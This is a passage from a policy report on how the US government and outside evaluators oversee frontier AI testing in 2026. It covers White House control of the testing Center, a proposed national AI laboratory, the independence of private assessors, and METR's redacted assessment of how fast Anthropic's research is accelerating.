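In October, Reuters, citing the news website The Information, reported a plan to move three of the Center's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the Center six months earlier, in about the same month that the first director started and left. A White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department and wanted the Center's leaders closer to where the administration makes decisions on AI. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the Center's officials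 had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Critics fear that the White House will politicize the Center's decisions, or that it will alter or mute findings to please the tech industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the Center more prominence and perhaps more money.

White House oversight could give the Center's results more influence, but it could also lead to muted findings, as critics fear. The Center can't stop a release by itself, so its results matter only if someone with power reads them, which is more likely if it reports to the White House. No public evidence shows that anyone has changed a finding, but Cairncross was reportedly among the officials who told the Center in June to pause its public reports, which gives the critics' worry some basis. The informal arrangement makes the problem worse because the Center belongs to Commerce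 on paper but answers to the White House in practice, so it is unclear who would be responsible for a suppressed result. If the president formally moved the Center, Congress could ask for the order and see who was in charge.

More money and a return to publishing assessments of named models would each be some evidence for the optimistic view. The White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the Center. It pointed instead to a risk report Trump had commissioned from his council of science advisers, and to his new Super Intelligence Force.

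### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the task force on 4 October 2026 and chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it. According to AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), it will coordinate the federal effort to keep America ahead in AI and is supposed to reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

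The members include Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, is also a member, although five days earlier Trump had left the commission off his list of agencies for dealing with AI misuse. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

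Trump's announcement doesn't assign the Force to write standards or test models, but the Force could still matter a good deal in deciding what happens after a test. Bessent's department helps lead the work on the classified benchmark, and Clayton's office shares responsibility with the NSA for the test methods that NSPM-11 ordered. If the NSA and Commerce disagreed about whether a model was too dangerous to sell, the Force would be a natural place to settle the dispute.

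It would be poorly suited to checking the testers, because several of its members run agencies whose work needs checking. Also, its main stated goal is American leadership in AI, and finding a leading American model unsafe could work against that goal.

### A national AI laboratory

The federation's laboratory proposal, written before the Center's latest name change, would address the staff shortage. Commerce would sponsor its own research center, the National AI Laboratory, outside the federal hiring rules and pay caps that limit the existing Center. The laboratory would develop ways to measure models, look for backdoors and jailbreaks, and advise on which models or chips might warrant export controls.

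The federation describes two possible sizes for the laboratory. A prototype with dozens of staff might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The federation compares the full version to the Software Engineering Institute, which has roughly 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million, 13 times the Center's. The Center would coordinate standards within the government and help oversee the laboratory, and the two would often exchange staff. The federation cites experts who think such laboratories do best when the sponsor sets the goals and lets the researchers choose the methods.

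The scheme would be slow to start, since recent centers of this kind at Homeland Security and Commerce took about 18 months to set up after they were first announced. Commerce, for example, took 17 months from its first notice about a cybersecurity center in April 2013 to a signed contract in September 2014. If Commerce announced the laboratory in January 2027, the laboratory might open in mid-2028. Commerce would also need steady funding from Congress and enough expertise of its own to judge the laboratory's work.

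The federation acknowledges that agencies have renewed such centers' contracts with little transparency and that some centers have taken on work beyond their original mission. It also notes that the Energy Department tightened oversight of its laboratories after concerns about how it managed them, and then drew complaints of micromanagement.

The laboratory would also have a less obvious conflict of interest, because it would support American AI exports while looking for flaws in American models. The Center already has a milder version of this conflict. The laboratory's researchers could publish, which would help, but the sponsor would presumably still have a say over security findings.

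### Private assessors

Private firms could start sooner, and the six companies that signed the September accord have already promised to hire independent auditors. Anthropic is working with the consulting firm Accenture and two nonprofits, SecureBio and METR, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It wants evaluators who have expertise in frontier models, own no shares in the company they evaluate, and do not depend on it financially or operationally.

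Those are sensible conditions, but Anthropic wrote them and decides who meets them. Relying on fees is a particular problem for an assessor in this market because there are so few customers. An accounting firm with a thousand clients can afford to lose one over a harsh audit, but an AI assessor that earned equal fees from all six signatories would lose a sixth of its income if one left.

The usual way to oversee testers is to accredit them, which would give someone the ongoing job of checking their work. But accreditation has to wait until people agree on how to test for dangerous capabilities. Until then, private assessors can offer informed opinions but can't really certify anything. Assessors would be less likely to lose clients over harsh findings if all the developers paid into a shared fund and a public body assigned the assessors.

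### METR inside Anthropic

METR, which tests frontier models, takes no payment from Anthropic for its assessments. In autumn 2026 it examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI is speeding up that research, models may gain dangerous abilities sooner than a testing schedule allows for.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time positions spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic let the team use its models for free, mostly to analyze the data.

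METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is quite uncertain. METR's main calculation gave 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. That may mean Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

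METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it. Much of this didn't reach the public. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, a broader claim than a finding about tasks with clear answers.

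The best argument for giving outsiders access is the difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

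METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers with only the public version of the risk report could not have known how close the models were to that threshold. Anthropic had written the threshold, measured itself against it and reported the result, which is the same combination of jobs that the federation criticizes at the NSA, but here METR checked the company's work.

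METR has criticized Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with too small a sample and badly framed questions.

The public can learn much less. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the evaluators could share their highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

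That is far better than silent editing, because readers know where the gaps are, but they still have to rely on METR's account of what the missing evidence shows. METR writes that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might arrive at 1.3 from the same internal data.

The access was also unusual, even for METR. Its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one interview (METR, 2026). METR had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. It drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. Both arrangements count as outside evaluation, so the weaker one could satisfy a law that required only "independent evaluation". To prevent that, the law would have to specify how long evaluators get,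 what they may see and who controls the text.

METR can't compel any company to give it access, and it can't act on its findings except by publishing them. A government office could read the unredacted report and state publicly whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusions, without repeating eleven weeks of work. Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that rivals might learn from the redacted material, and the Center already receives unreleased models from several of those rivals in confidence.
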